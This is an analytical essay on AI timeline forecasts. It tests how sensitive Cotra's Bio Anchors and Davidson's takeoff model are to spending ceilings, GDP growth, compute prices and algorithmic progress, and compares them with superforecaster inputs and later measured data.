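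| What limits spending in practice | The ceiling, from the 2040s | Chip production and the run share | Adjustment costs and the value of consuming now |

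## How much do the forecast dates depend on the ceiling and on GDP growth?

With Cotra's best-guess inputs and a sharp ceiling, spending doesn't reach the limit until around 2047. If TAI becomes affordable in 2040, that date is therefore the same whether the ceiling is 1% of frontier GDP or 10%.

The effect on later dates is easy to estimate, though the calculation here is not Cotra's own. Once spending is at the ceiling, effective compute grows at about 59% a year. A ceiling ten times higher would eventually allow ten times as much effective compute in any given year, and growth at 59% supplies the same factor of ten in a few years anyway:

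ln 10 ÷ 0.59 = 3.9 years

A tenfold change in the ceiling, up or down, therefore moves the date by at most about four years.

| TAI date with a 1% ceiling | With a 10% ceiling | With a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2050 | 2049 | 2054 |
| 2060 | 2056 | 2064 |

Lowering the spending ceiling shifts a forecast date near 2050 more than raising it does. Spending would reach a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP around 2038, so the full delay would build up by 2047. Raising the ceiling to 10% would make no difference until spending passed the original ceiling around 2047, only about three years before 2050.

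These changes are large in dollar terms. One percent of US GDP in 2050 is about $510 billion, and 10% is $5.1 trillion. But FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic multiplier together grow 56% a year, so effective compute grows tenfold every four years without any increase in spending.

The four-year limit assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic progress has already run out, effective compute grows at only 31% a year once spending reaches the ceiling, and a tenfold higher ceiling shifts the dates by more than seven years. Late in the century, when chips have levelled off too, the shift could be decades. Even then, the forecast probabilities would change little, because Cotra is so uncertain about how much compute TAI requires. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes her distribution as running from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Each order of magnitude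 holds about 4% of the probability on average, so a tenfold higher ceiling would raise the chance of TAI by 2100 by roughly four percentage points.

The rate of GDP growth matters even less. If the US economy grew at 2% a year from 2020 instead of 3%, GDP and the spending ceiling would both be about 25% smaller in 2050. That would delay a forecast date of 2050 by about half a year. By 2100, GDP would be less than half as large, a difference of only a third of an order of magnitude.

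Some ceiling is still necessary. Without one, spending that doubled every 2.5 years would pass the whole of US GDP around 2066.

### A test with much slower spending

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a published test of the spending inputs. Its 2022 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 of them answered each question relevant to Bio Anchors. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. They kept the model's 1% ceiling and 3% growth rate because the tournament had not asked about either.

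| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
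| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative ones a date after 2100.

Hadshar names the doubling time of spending as the largest cause of the difference but doesn't say how many years it accounts for. A rough calculation can separate its effect from the others. On the superforecasters' path, the largest run in 2050 costs about $275 million, roughly 1,900 times (3.3 orders of magnitude) less than Cotra's $510 billion. The superforecasters also expect compute prices to fall more slowly, which adds another 0.9 orders of magnitude to the shortfall after allowing for their slightly lower starting price. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets little of this, because Cotra's model caps such progress at a few orders of magnitude, and both sets of inputs use up most of that by 2050.

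Spending therefore causes more than three quarters of the shortfall. Changing only the two spending inputs would move a 2050 date to about 2071, while changing only the price inputs would move it to about 2061. Changing both would move it to 2088, close to the published median, which suggests that the breakdown is about right.

None of this delay comes from the ceiling. At the superforecasters' growth rate, the largest run in 2100 costs about $17 billion, while the ceiling of 1% of US GDP is $2.2 trillion. The ceiling could be a hundred times lower and still not bind this century. The test measures the effect of a low starting point and slow growth, and both forecasts now look too low. The largest run in Epoch AI's database had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, a level that the superforecasters' path reaches only around 2050.

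The tournament's participants also would not endorse its result as a forecast. Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The survey defined TAI as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. She had become less confident of a $1 billion training run by 2025, so higher spending can't explain the change. She also raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. In the model, this has the same effect as ten times more money. At 84% annual growth, the rate before spending reaches the ceiling, it moves the forecast less than three years earlier, so most of the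 ten-year revision must have other causes.

### Sensitivity tests of Davidson's model

The Full Takeoff Model gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 when Davidson applies the Bio Anchors method to the same compute requirements. Davidson attributes about two years of the difference to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run, and about six to AI that speeds up hardware and software research and raises GDP. The two-year effect roughly matches Cotra's estimates, in which a ceiling four times higher brings the date forward by at most 2.3 years.

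The compute requirement has a much larger effect. When Davidson lowered its median from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median forecast date moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years for each order of magnitude.

Davidson also tested how each parameter affects takeoff speed by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Takeoff speed here means the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The compute requirement had the largest effect, followed by the gap in effective compute between those two milestones. Davidson's list of the most important parameters has five others, which mostly concern the returns to research and how easily AI can automate it. The list includes no spending ceiling, as one would expect when most simulations end before reaching one. Its omission is only weak evidence about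 dates, because a parameter can change the date of AGI without changing takeoff speed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also calls the test a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

In the same simulations, even very fast GDP growth adds little to the forecast because hardware and software improve much faster. One year before full automation, the median result has gross world product doubling every 0.7 years, FLOP per dollar every 0.3 years and software every 0.2 years. GDP growth then contributes about a sixth as much to effective compute as the other two combined. Its contribution also comes later. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation becomes the main source of growth in research inputs once AI does about 25% of cognitive tasks, but it doesn't become the main source of growth in compute spending until AI does 45%.

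### Crox's comparison with the data

A 2025 review by John Crox compared Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data and found that he had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten summarises the review and applies most of it to Cotra's Bio Anchors too. Cotra and Davidson both forecast spending and FLOP per dollar fairly well, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had forecast. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

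The post gives 3.6 both as the forecast figure and as the measured growth of physical compute before any adjustment for algorithms, so one of the two may be a mistake. If both are right, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error and physical compute for the rest. Part of the growth in physical compute came from longer training runs, which the post says both forecasters ignored. Cotra's dollar term covers them in principle, since a run that lasts twice as long on rented chips costs twice as much.

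Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. The post argues that she should have shortened it instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while the most advanced models still had many. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

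An error in a growth rate is much more serious than an error in a ceiling because it compounds. Over ten years, the difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold annual progress grows to a factor of more than 4,000, while a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten stays wrong by a factor of ten.

### Fixed values and false precision

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected to how Cotra handled such inputs. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argues that her model is overconfident because it uses single fixed values for variables such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. The final dates therefore reflect her uncertainty about the compute requirement but not about these inputs. Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

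*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* extends the objection to willingness to spend. Its author thought proper distributions would make the forecast wider and later, mainly because compute prices had recently been halving every three to four years instead of every 2.5. A reader replied that more uncertainty should also raise the chance of TAI by 2030, since it makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, and Crox's results support this.

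Hobbhahn's objection is much stronger for growth rates than for the ceiling. If the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of GDP, a 2050 date would range only from 2049 to 2054, so a distribution for the ceiling alone would do little to correct the overconfidence. Lengthening the doubling time of spending from 2.5 to 8.4 years, even from Cotra's starting point of $1 billion, would delay the same date by seven to twelve years, depending on whether algorithms were still improving.

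### If the ceiling binds in the 2030s

Training costs have grown faster than Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time, so spending could reach 1% of GDP well before 2047. In Epoch AI's database, they have risen tenfold since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about once a year. The growth in physical compute that Crox used implies a faster rate. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and FLOP per dollar improves at 28% a year, spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year.

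The table shows roughly when one run would cost 1% of US GDP at each rate. It starts in mid-2026 with a run that costs either $500 million, in line with the database, or $5 billion, the top of the range that Cisco's president gave.

| Cost of the largest run in 2026 | Doubling every year | Growing 2.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2036 | 2033 |
| $5 billion | 2033 | 2031 |

Crox's corrected date of 2030 falls before all of these dates, so the ceiling has no effect in that forecast. The ceiling matters if TAI needs much more compute than the largest runs of the early 2030s can supply. If algorithms kept improving at the measured rate, effective compute would grow about 4-fold a year after spending reached the ceiling, instead of 10.7-fold. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to full automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which would take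 6.5 years at the slower rate instead of 3.9.

The delay could be much longer, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Davidson allows for the possibility that a shortage of compute holds back software progress. In an extreme case, algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion as the growth of physical compute.

| | Growth of effective compute | Time for four orders of magnitude |
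|---|---|---|
| Before the ceiling | 10.7-fold a year | 3.9 years |
| At the ceiling, algorithms unaffected | 4.1-fold a year | 6.5 years |
| At the ceiling, algorithms slow with compute | 1.8-fold a year | 16 years |

A tenfold higher spending ceiling would bring the forecast dates forward by about 1.6 years if slower compute growth didn't affect algorithmic progress, and by more than seven years if algorithmic progress slowed with it. The true effect is probably between the two, since some algorithmic ideas need few experiments and researchers can move compute from other uses into research.

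A slowdown would also delay when AI starts to speed up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that Davidson's model and GATE added this speed-up to the Bio Anchors method. In two runs of the AI Futures Project's model, different changes to the inputs delayed the automated coder to around the start of 2040. In both runs, superintelligence followed about four years and two months later, probably because compute is growing more slowly by then, whatever caused the delay.

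Spending may slow before it reaches any fixed share of GDP. In *GATE*, adjustment costs apply to both compute and ordinary capital, so shortages of power stations or buildings, as well as chips, can slow growth. If that happened while training runs still cost far less than 1% of GDP, AI progress would slow as it does at the ceiling, and raising the ceiling would not speed it up.
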